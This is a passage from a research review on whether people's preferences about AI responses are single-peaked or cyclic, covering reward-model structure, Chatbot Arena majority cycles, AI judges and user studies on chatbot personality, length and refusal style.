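Annotators might also fall into a few types, each with its own preferences. PAL, a 2024 method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, places each person somewhere among a few prototypes. Bose and colleagues included PAL in their test on 40 Reddit raters. It did 4.5 percentage points better than one model for everybody with 100 comparisons per rater, but only 0.4 points better with 150. That is little evidence of distinct types, though 40 raters are too few to rule them out.

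Other models divide prompts instead of people. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models with several components, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes. When they trained five experts on Reddit answers and encouraged them to specialize, the experts came to specialize in academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. The router's only input is the prompt, so it weights the experts identically for any two people who ask the same question, and five experts therefore do not imply five kinds of people.

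Counting types of annotators is impossible if the data don't record who made which choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares. Suppose users split 50–50 on each pair of the caution settings Low, Medium and High. This would happen if half of them ranked the settings Low, Medium, High and the other half ranked them in reverse, which is a single-peaked profile. It would also happen if all six possible rankings were equally common, but then every setting would be somebody's last choice, so the profile would not be single-peaked on any axis.

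Halpern and colleagues also prove that a small set of reward functions can approximate the vote shares of any population, for much the same reason that small opinion polls work. If a researcher drew 25 people at random and knew their full preferences, the vote shares among them would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the population's, however many dimensions people differed on. A small set of reward functions that matches the votes can therefore help a developer represent a range of views, but it is not evidence that disagreement is low-dimensional.

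### Asking the same person twice

Forced choices also hide whether people disagree at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would all split 50–50 between two responses. In one, everybody has a weak preference that changes from moment to moment. In another, half the people firmly prefer the first response and half the second. In the third, nobody has a preference, and people pick at random because the form requires an answer. Researchers cannot distinguish these populations using anonymous forced choices, however many people take part.

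Asking some annotators the same question twice separates the firm split from the other two. Saravanan and colleagues code the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people's average answers. They prove that:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

Suppose two randomly chosen people disagree about a pair 50% of the time, and a person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. Then τ is 2 × (0.50 − 0.20), or 0.60. With an even split, τ would be 1 if everybody had a firm view and 0 if nobody did. Repeating questions doesn't distinguish people whose preferences fluctuate from people who have none, so annotators also need a way to say that they have no preference.

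The paper supports these results with proofs and artificial data but does not apply them to real annotators. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting preference is accounted for. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, disagreement will look more persistent than it is, so researchers should leave some time between the two questions.

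Repeating a question can show whether an annotator has a lasting preference between two particular responses, and fitting personal weights can show whether that preference helps predict the annotator's choices on other prompts. If repeated questions showed that annotators in Community Alignment consistently disagree with each other, but personal weights still did not improve predictions, their preferences would be stable but specific to particular prompts.

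### What these models can say about single peaks

A low-rank model can represent a favorite level of something, but only with the right features. Let s be a response's position on a scale such as caution, and t a person's ideal point. The squared-distance utility from the roll-call models then expands to:

−(s − t)² = −s² + 2ts − t²

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one the person prefers and can be dropped. The remaining terms form a low-rank model with two directions, s² and s. Everyone's weight on s² is −1, and each person's weight on s is 2t. In the notation of Reward Basis Decomposition, the weight on s² belongs entirely to the shared part, and only the weight on s differs between people. One dimension of disagreement therefore requires K = 2. Ideal points on m scales require K = m + 1, because the squared terms can share one direction.

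The next table places Low, Medium and High caution at 0, 1 and 2 on the scale. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the users from the three-level example, and "Chloe, changed" is the version of Chloe who likes Medium least.

| User | Weight on s² | Weight on s | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Ben | −1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Chloe | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe, changed | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

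The first three users have a weight of −1 on s², so their preferences are single-peaked. After the change, Chloe's weight is positive, so she likes both ends better than the middle. A model that requires everyone's weight on s² to be negative can't represent her, so a good fit would not show that preferences are single-peaked, and the same is true of NOMINATE.

In a model without s², a positive weight on s ranks the settings High, Medium, Low, and a negative weight ranks them Low, Medium, High. Both rankings are single-peaked, but no weight makes Medium the favorite, so the model can't represent Ben's ranking. The best fit for someone who likes the middle is often a weight near zero, which also describes someone who doesn't care.

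Suppose Nora's ideal answer is 500 words long. She prefers 400 words to 200, and 800 to 1,000. Both pairs differ by 200 words, but she picks the longer answer in the first and the shorter one in the second. A model that uses only the difference in length must predict "longer" both times or "shorter" both times, so it gets one wrong. The models in Movva et al. and Luo et al. start from differences between embeddings, so they have this limitation unless the embeddings already contain something like a squared length. This may be one reason personal weights seem to add so little. If many people prefer a medium length, tone or level of caution but differ over the exact point, a model without squared terms could miss much of their disagreement.

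One version of PAL can represent a peak because it scores a response by its distance from the person's ideal point. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, responses personalized with PAL beat the original ones 61% of the time after 20 answers per user, compared with 85% for their own method. But the test used simulated users who each wanted more or less of certain traits, such as length. None wanted a medium amount, so the test could not show whether ideal points describe real people better.

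AI responses are better suited than roll-call votes to looking for peaks, because the length of a response can be counted directly, while a bill's position has to be estimated from the votes themselves. Researchers could add length and squared length to a model and give each annotator their own weight on both. A clearly positive weight on squared length would suggest two peaks if the annotator's least-liked length fell within the range tested. If it fell outside that range, the annotator would prefer longer or shorter answers throughout, and the ranking would still be single-peaked. Annotators would need to compare answers of at least three lengths that differed as little as possible in other ways.

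## Majority cycles in comparisons of AI models and their outputs

Human votes on AI models sometimes form majority cycles, in which each model in a loop beats the next. The best-documented cycles involve nearly tied models, and usually one model still beats all the others. The cycles don't show that people want conflicting things from AI, because different people vote on different pairs of models and write different prompts. A cycle among responses that the same people ranked would prove that their preferences are not single-peaked, but the large public datasets can't be used for that test.

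### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them.

The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into scores. On its scale, the predicted probability that model i beats model j is:

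1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Here r_i and r_j are the two models' scores. A 100-point lead implies a 64% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead implies 76%.

Scores like these rule out cycles by assumption. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so the scores predict that A beats C even if most voters prefer C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to rock, paper, scissors, where all three moves would get the same score, like the three caution settings in the earlier cycle.

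Scores can mislead even without a cycle. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. If the contest includes ten copies of B, the fitted scores predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because most of the votes involve B.

### Separating scores from cycles

Log odds provide a test of whether scores can describe a set of win rates. The log odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 0.41 at 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's, on a suitable scale. So the log odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. If they don't, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three win rates.

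HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, applies this idea to any number of models. It finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences from the observed log odds. Its share is the sum of its squares divided by the sum of the squares of the observed log odds, with the same weights.

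Here are three possible sets of results for three models, with equal numbers of votes on each pair:

| | Scores fit exactly | A wins by too little | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B beats C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A beats C | 69% | 60% | 40% |
| Sum of log odds around the loop | 0 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Best-fitting scores predict for A against B | 60% | 57% | 50% |
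| Best-fitting scores predict for A against C | 69% | 63% | 50% |
| Cyclic share | 0% | 11% | 100% |

In the middle column, the log odds are 0.405 for each win. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, they sum to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405. HodgeRank divides this sum equally among the three pairs, so each has a cyclic part of 0.135. Subtracting that from A's log odds against B leaves 0.27, a win rate of 57%. The cyclic share is 0.135²/0.405², or one-ninth.

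The middle column has no majority cycle, since A beats both of the others. A cyclic part therefore shows that scores fit imperfectly, but not that a majority cycle exists. Random variation also creates a cyclic part. With 100 votes on a pair, the observed win rate will often be 5 percentage points too high or too low, so the log odds will hardly ever add up to exactly zero even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

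### How large the cyclic part is

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether the cyclic part of Chatbot Arena votes is larger than chance would produce. The data contained 57,477 battles among 64 models. Xing excluded ties (31% of battles) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. To estimate the share expected by chance, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes of the same size. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulated sets and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. It reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

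The part that chance cannot explain is small. After a correction for random variation, even the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit. That is roughly the loss from predicting a 50% win rate when the true rate is 52%. An error of this size matters for predicting which of two models people usually prefer only when the models are almost equal.

The result also depends somewhat on how Xing handled the data. It remained significant when the minimum was 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. But when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the p-value rose to 0.06, and it rose further when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. The 74 pairs are only 15% of the possible pairs among the 32 models, and the site chose which pairs people saw.

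### Which models form cycles

Lanctot and colleagues looked for majority cycles directly in an earlier release of Chatbot Arena data, which covered 33,000 conversations and 20 models from 2023. They found one among three small models in the lower half of the ranking. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat chatglm-6b by 20 votes, chatglm-6b beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy by 2 votes, and gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes. GPT-4 beat every other model.

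This cycle is fragile. In the win counts that Lanctot and colleagues report, a single ranking of the 20 models agrees with the majority on all but three of the 190 pairs. Two of the three are ties, and the third is chatglm-6b's two-vote win over gpt4all-13b-snoozy. If one person had voted the other way on that pair, it would have been a tie too, and the data would have contained no majority cycle.

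Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked seven datasets for a Condorcet winner. They were designing a low-cost method for finding the best model, and the method works only if there is a Condorcet winner.

| Dataset | Condorcet winner | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| Arena, questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Yes |
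| Arena, web search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | No |
| Arena, image generation | "Model A" (names withheld) | Yes |
| Arena conversations from 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes |
| TigerLab, video generation | StableVideoDiffusion | Yes |
| TigerLab, image generation | PlayGroundV2.5 | No |

All seven datasets had a Condorcet winner among the models included. Four had majority cycles, but the one in the 2023 conversations is the same cycle that Lanctot and colleagues found, so it is not independent evidence.

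None of the seven satisfied a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, this condition requires A to beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies it. The middle column of the earlier table only just satisfies it, and would fail if A had beaten C 59% of the time instead of 60%. Gharat and colleagues don't allow for random variation in the observed win rates, so some of these violations, and some of the cycles, may be due to chance.

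Majority cycles can easily arise when models are closely matched, as in the Arena image-generation data. Model B beat D with 52% of votes, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. These three models and a fourth, E, all had win rates between 48% and 52% against one another. If four models are equally good and a separate group of voters decides each pair, each model has an even chance of winning each contest. Of the 64 equally likely sets of winners, 40 contain a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is 62.5%.

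The Condorcet winners are harder to attribute to chance. If all eight models in that dataset had been equally good, the chance that one would beat all the others would have been about 6%. Model A beat each of the other seven with 60% to 74% of the votes. A cycle among the other models in such a group makes no difference to a developer who needs only the best one.

### Cycles without conflicting preferences

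A cycle among AI models can arise even if everybody agrees about every response. Suppose that a third of prompts ask for code, a third for stories and a third for translations, and that everyone agrees on the quality of the models' answers:

| Prompt | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C |
| Story | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

A beats B on code and translations, B beats C on code and stories, and C beats A on stories and translations. Each model therefore gets two-thirds of the votes against one rival. The cycle comes entirely from the mix of prompts, and a developer could avoid it by choosing a model for each kind of task.

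Lanctot and colleagues observed a cycle in automatic scores rather than votes. They tested seven instructions for summarizing descriptions of invented tourist destinations. Each summary was scored on how many questions a reader could answer from it, with a penalty for length. Three of the instructions formed a cycle, each beating the next on three of the five tasks. Telling the model to use complex and impressive language beat telling it to stick to the facts, which beat telling it to keep whatever might interest tourists, which beat asking for impressive language.

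Changes in who votes can have the same effect. Models join and leave Chatbot Arena at different times, so the visitors who compared A with B may not resemble those who compared B with C. If the first group were mostly programmers and the second mostly students, each result in a cycle could be correct for the people who voted on it, even if the cycle as a whole didn't describe any one group's preferences.

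Xing's own explanation is inattention. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over another are:

log odds = η + β·Δ

Δ is how much better the first response would seem after careful thought, β measures how well voters notice that difference, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a liking for neat layout. A 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good (Δ is 0) or that voters miss an important difference between them (β is close to 0), and votes alone can't show which is true.

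If β varies from pair to pair, Bradley–Terry scores can rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. In an example based on one of Xing's, A is best, B is second and C is worst. Voters easily see that B is better than C but have trouble judging A against either of them. A gets 60% of the votes against each of them, and B gets 88% against C. B gets a higher score than A because its average win rate is 64%, compared with 60% for A.

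Inattention alone can produce a cyclic part but not a majority cycle, because if η is 0, the better response gets at least half of the votes however careless the voters are. A majority cycle also requires bias. Suppose voters can easily tell that A is better than B and B is better than C, but the difference between A and C lies in technical details that few people check. If C has the neatest layout, voters may choose it over A for that reason, which completes the cycle.

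The results by prompt type give the inattention theory a little support. On coding prompts, where Xing expected answers to be hardest to judge, the cyclic share was 8.1%, compared with 4.5% expected by chance. On creative prompts it was 4.1%, compared with 2.9%, and on math prompts there was no excess. But the coding result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088). Coding prompts also vary a lot, and one model may be better at Python while another is better at web design. Xing accepts that pooling different prompts and voters could explain the cyclic part as well as inattention could.

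### What a clean test would need

To find out whether conflicting preferences cause a cycle, researchers would need the same people to rank the same three or more responses to the same prompt. Differences in prompts or voters between comparisons could not then explain a cycle. One person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle would have to come from combining different people's rankings.

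None of the large datasets discussed so far meets these conditions. Chatbot Arena visitors write their own prompts and usually compare only two responses. MultiPref's annotators also judged only pairs, and a pair cannot form a cycle. PRISM and Community Alignment rarely or never show how different people rank the same responses.

The closest example may be OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that in 2023 asked several people to rank the same replies. It combined their rankings using a voting method that always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one. However, its main public dataset contains only the combined rankings, so it can't be used to tell how often the individual rankings produced a majority cycle.

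A clean test would also need many people if the responses were close in quality. Distinguishing a 52% majority from an even split takes about 2,500 people. Cycles often arise by chance in small groups, so a few annotators per prompt could reveal only cycles with very lopsided majorities.

### Why theory predicts so many cycles

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no majority cycle. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how people rank responses, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, a much more pessimistic conclusion than the data suggest.

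The simplest assumption is that every ranking is equally likely. With three people and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only when the three people hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, or the reverse of each. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the three people in 6 ways, which makes 12 combinations. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 1/18.

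A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three. When all rankings are equally likely, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of the ten has a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%. The chance of a cycle somewhere among the thirty responses is therefore at least 44%. With 99 responses it is at least 85%, and with 300 it is at least 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because this calculation ignores cycles among responses from different groups.

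With three people and random rankings, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

Random rankings are a poor model of people's preferences because they leave out what people agree about. They imply that a wrong or nonsensical answer is as likely to be someone's favorite as a helpful one. They also leave out any common structure in people's disagreements. For example, if everyone's preferences were single-peaked on one axis, an odd number of people could never produce a majority cycle, however many responses there were. Liu and colleagues themselves call the assumption of random rankings strong and often unrealistic.

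They therefore extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each response a weight so that some can be generally better than others. Each person picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows while the number of people stays the same.

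But this result is about small groups rather than divided populations. Under the Luce model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If everyone in a large population voted, the response with the higher weight would almost certainly win each contest, so there would be no cycle. In this model, a panel of three produces cycles because the votes of so few people vary widely by chance. A developer could make cycles less likely by asking more people.

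Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also has little bearing on the small sets of responses that annotators usually compare. They recommend training methods that work directly with pairwise preferences. One such method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. The idealized method always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it chooses at random among at least three responses, so people who ask the same question may get different answers.

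### Cycles within a single AI judge

Developers often use an AI model instead of people to compare responses because it is faster and cheaper. A single AI judge can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which makes its choices intransitive. This differs from a majority cycle, which can occur even when each person's ranking is consistent.

A judge can be intransitive without having unusual preferences. One that chose at random within each pair would be intransitive over three responses a quarter of the time. A judge that always preferred the response it saw first would also be intransitive if the pairs were shown as A then B, B then C, and C then A. Showing each pair in both orders can expose this bias.

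In 2025, Yi Xu and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 made intransitive choices when it acted as a judge comparing models' answers. Many automatic tests compare every model with one fixed baseline, and the intransitivity made the resulting ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues got rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's by having the judge compare every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This made the ranking less dependent on any one comparison, though the judge's choices were still inconsistent.

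Inconsistent choices can also come from a mixture of several consistent orderings. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Multiple latent orderings* (2026) estimates that the human answers correspond to about 2.6 effective orderings.

This estimate suggests that one ranking is not enough to describe the answers, but it does not show whether they contain a majority cycle. Two rankings can't produce a cycle, because the larger group wins every contest, or every disagreement is a tie if the groups are equal. Three can, depending on which rankings they are and how many people hold each one. An effective number is often calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. By that formula, each row of this table has about 2.6 effective orderings:

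| Rank x, y, z | Rank y, z, x | Rank z, x, y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 28% | 20% | x beats y and z, and y beats z |
| 45% | 40% | 15% | x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |

In the first row, the largest group has a majority, so its ranking always wins. In the second, no group has a majority and there is a cycle. The number of different rankings doesn't determine whether preferences are single-peaked, since four different rankings of three options can all be single-peaked on the same axis, while the three rankings in the table cannot.

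## Whether people have one preferred level of an adjustable AI setting

Single-peaked preferences should be easiest to find when people choose the level of one adjustable setting, such as warmth, length or caution, because the options come in order. In some experiments, moderate levels got the best average ratings. But in the main ones, each person saw only one level, so we can't tell from them whether individuals have one peak. In a small study where the same people used three levels of a chatbot's personality, more than half ranked the middle one last.

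### A trial of relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to an AI that tries to befriend them. Such an AI jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had life experiences, shares details about itself and signals that it cares about the user. The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. They varied the strength of the behavior by multiplying the vector by one of five numbers: −1 (coldest and most formal), −0.5, 0 (the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B), +0.5 and +1 (most relationship-seeking).

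Written instructions to the model would have been a weaker control because users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models at extreme settings shifted by less than 0.25 points.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of the five levels. They also randomized whether people discussed personal problems or UK policy, and whether the model had memory of earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

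After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. On average, people with the two relationship-seeking versions rated it 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than people with the two cold versions did. These ratings were highest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking and fell at the top of the scale, with engagement highest at +0.5. Helpfulness ratings did not differ (+0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3).

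The relationship-seeking versions' lead over the cold versions in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People also became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers classified 23% of participants as liking the AI less over time but wanting it more. A person's preferred level may therefore depend on whether researchers ask about enjoyment, usefulness or the wish to continue.

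### Why a peak in the average is not a peak in each person

Random assignment makes the trial's curve a fair estimate of how average ratings change with the level. It doesn't reveal the shape of anyone's own curve, because each person met only one level. The average can have one peak when individuals have two, and two peaks when individuals have one, as these invented ratings show:

| Person | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
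|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Leo | 50 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| *Average of Maya and Leo* | 40 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 50 |
| Ruth | 40 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Sam | 10 | 20 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| *Average of Ruth and Sam* | 25 | 55 | 40 | 55 | 25 |

Maya has peaks at 0 and +1, and Leo has peaks at −0.5 and +0.5. Their average has a single peak at +0.5, which is a low point between Maya's two peaks. A trial that randomly assigned many people like Maya and Leo to the five levels would find a curve much like the real one. Ruth and Sam each have one peak, but a researcher who saw only their average might conclude that people dislike the unmodified model.

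An average over three levels is slightly more informative. A person with two peaks must rate the middle level lowest, so if everybody had two peaks, the average would be lowest there too. An average with one peak therefore means that some people don't have two, but most people still might. For example, if 60% of people rate the levels 60, 50 and 60, and the other 40% rate them 20, 80 and 20, the averages are 44, 62 and 44.

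This limits what we can learn from an experiment by Rahman and Desai (2025) in *Vibe Check*. They had 150 people plan a trip with a chatbot that had five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, all set to low, medium or high. Each person used one version. The medium version got higher ratings than the low one on all six measures, which included trust and enjoyment, and clearly higher ratings than the high one on perceived intelligence and likeability.

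Rahman and Desai also found that people gave better ratings to chatbots whose personality resembled their own. This fits with each person having a single peak near their own personality. However, most people are probably closer to the medium chatbot than to either extreme, so a general liking for medium personalities could produce much of the same pattern.

Experiments that compare only two levels of a setting can't test whether preferences are single-peaked, because any ranking of two options is single-peaked. *Mind the Style* (2026), for example, compares a friendly chatbot with a direct one, with different people using each.

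### The calibration study

Before the main trial, Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector on 297 people and did show each person several levels. Participants rated three prepared conversations, one each at a negative level, 0 and a positive level. They then rated a live conversation at a random level between −1.5 and +1.5. In a later task, they chatted with four versions at once and ranked them twice, once by how relationship-seeking they were and once by preference.

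The researchers analyzed these answers for the group as a whole. Their model of the ratings allows some people to give higher scores than others but gives everyone's curve the same shape. Their model of the rankings uses a single score for each level, shared by everybody. Neither model can show how many people have two peaks.

The preference rankings could test this directly, and the researchers have made their data public. With four levels, about 99 of the 297 people would fit the intended axis by chance. A much higher number would be good evidence of individual peaks. The second ranking would help explain misfits because it shows whether the person noticed the intended order. But each participant ranked the versions by preference only once, so a lucky joke or a dull reply could have changed their ranking.

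### Studies in which the same people compared three levels

*User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest published evidence about individuals. In the study, 34 people used three chatbots that asked about daily stress, spending four days with each. The researchers designed one chatbot to seem introverted, one average and one extraverted, and varied the order in which people used them. At the end, participants ranked all three. The counts below are based on the first choices and percentages reported in the study.

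| Chatbot | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 6 | 19 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| Extraverted | 21 | 7 | 6 |

On the axis the researchers designed, a ranking is single-peaked if it doesn't put the average chatbot last. Only 15 of the 34 people (44%) ranked the chatbots this way, well below the 67% expected from random rankings. An axis with the extraverted chatbot in the middle fits 28 people (82%), but mainly because few people disliked that chatbot. Although most rankings weren't single-peaked on the intended axis, the group still had a clear favorite. The extraverted chatbot was the first choice of 21 people, a majority, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

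Participants did not perceive the three levels as intended, which weakens the evidence of double peaks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the extraverted chatbot's extraversion at 4.01, but rated the average and introverted ones nearly the same, at 3.41 and 3.32. People may have ranked the average chatbot last for some reason other than its extraversion, and several called it robotic or impersonal.

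In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) separated the levels more clearly. They showed 51 people three replies of similar length to each of twelve situations, such as a promotion, a breakup and a death. The replies were unemotional, moderately emotional or deeply emotional, and all participants said afterward that they had noticed this order. Average satisfaction was 4.96, 7.98 and 7.96, respectively. Ratings varied more for deep replies than for moderate ones (a standard deviation of 2.18 against 1.32), so some people probably liked the deep replies much less than others did.

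The moderate replies' high and consistent ratings make widespread double peaks unlikely here. But the ratings are averages, so they can't rule this out, because they don't show how many people rated the moderate style below both of the others. In the main task, participants chose only their favorite style for each situation, which doesn't show how they would rank the other two.

In *Examining User Preference for Agreeableness in Chatbots* (Völkel and Kaya, 2021), 30 people used agreeable, neutral and disagreeable versions of a chatbot. More agreeable people had a stronger preference for the agreeable version, but the researchers did not find that less agreeable people had a stronger preference for the disagreeable one. According to Rahman and Desai, most users tended to like disagreeable chatbots less, whatever their own personality. If nearly everyone wants at least a fairly agreeable assistant,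 people's preferred levels would cluster toward one end of the scale, and they would disagree only about how agreeable it should be.

People may disagree more about empathy. In a pilot study of exercise-coaching chatbots for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying, but the empathetic one easier to use. The pilot suggested that people differ in how much empathy they notice and want, so the researchers had each participant in the main study use several versions.

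### Length

In most of the evidence about length, researchers observed choices and outcomes without setting the length themselves. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that people comparing two answers to a medical case usually prefer the longer one. But longer answers may also contain more information, and comparing two answers at a time doesn't show at what length a person would stop wanting a longer one.

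Longer replies can also be associated with worse results. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) finds that, among students who were already confused, the odds of showing understanding next were about 20% lower for each extra 100 words in the tutor's reply. Students showed understanding least often after the longest quarter of replies. Harder questions may have prompted longer replies, so shortening the replies might not have helped.

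People differ in how much they reward longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how strongly length raises each person's ratings, and reports that people who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations rewarded length less. This is evidence of lasting differences in taste, but a single weight on length isn't enough to identify a person's favorite length.

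*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews research on how assistants should communicate. Most of the studies it covers found no single best setting, because what worked depended on the task, the circumstances and what people already knew. In one test of a working voice assistant, no reply style did best overall, and people's personalities did not predict which reply length they preferred. The lack of an overall favorite could mean that people don't care about style, or that equal numbers want opposite things. None of these results show how much the same person likes the same answer at three or more lengths.

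### Caution and refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, come closest to testing a caution setting. They had 480 Americans rate responses to requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the motive. Before each one, participants read a motive to adopt, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to offend people with. The responses were of five kinds:

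- a direct refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a refusal that offers information on a safer topic;
- partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable details, and doesn't mention that anything is missing;
- a full answer.

Full answers got the best average ratings, whatever the motive. Partial compliance came next, and reduced positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals were rated slightly higher than refusals that changed the topic, so the average rating does not rise steadily along the list. Explaining a refusal is more open than changing the topic, so people may be judging openness as well as caution.

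Each participant saw one refusal of each kind and four full answers, but the requests differed. Someone who liked a full answer about jokes and disliked a vague one about privacy may have cared more about the subject than the level of caution. The study therefore doesn't show how each person's preference varies with the level of caution. It also put participants in the position of the person asking. A parent choosing a setting for a child might prefer refusals, and in existing datasets, how much people like refusals on average depends heavily on whose requests they judge.

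Zheng and colleagues also tested reward models that developers use in training. These models often scored partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, and some also ranked full answers first, at least for requests that looked harmful. If a reward model does both, its scores have two peaks on a scale from refusal to full answer, even though average user ratings show no dip at partial compliance. Training an assistant on that model's scores would push it away from partial compliance.

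### When a partial answer is the worst option

Some users may prefer either a full answer or a clean refusal to a hedged reply. The voting literature has two standard examples of the same pattern. Some parents want either generous spending on public schools or very little, because if the schools were middling, they would pay for private education on top of their taxes. During the Vietnam War, some Americans favored either a much larger military effort or withdrawal, and considered a limited war the worst choice.

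The school example suggests when to expect users' preferences over an assistant's caution to have two peaks. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant about a drug dose. A full answer is worth 10 to her, a vague one 4 and a refusal 0. Having to read either answer subtracts 2 from its value, and afterward she can still use another source instead of the answer.

| Her other source | Refusal | Vague answer | Full answer |
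|---|---|---|---|
| A poor website, worth 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| A pharmacist, worth 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

If she has only the website, she uses the vague answer, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and her preferences are single-peaked. If she can also ask a pharmacist, the vague answer delays her, so she prefers a refusal to it and her preferences have two peaks. Double peaks should therefore be more common among people with good alternatives, such as professionals, and in cases where a vague answer could mislead someone into thinking it was complete.

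### Different settings for different tasks

A person's preferences can have a single peak for each task but two peaks for a setting that has to cover every task. Suppose Yusuf wants 100 words when he asks for a fact and 800 when he asks for an explanation, and he asks for each equally often. A fixed length of 100 words scores 10 on facts and 1 on explanations, 800 words scores 1 and 10, and 450 words scores 3 on both. The totals are 11 for 100 words, 6 for 450 and 11 for 800, so the compromise is the worst of the three.

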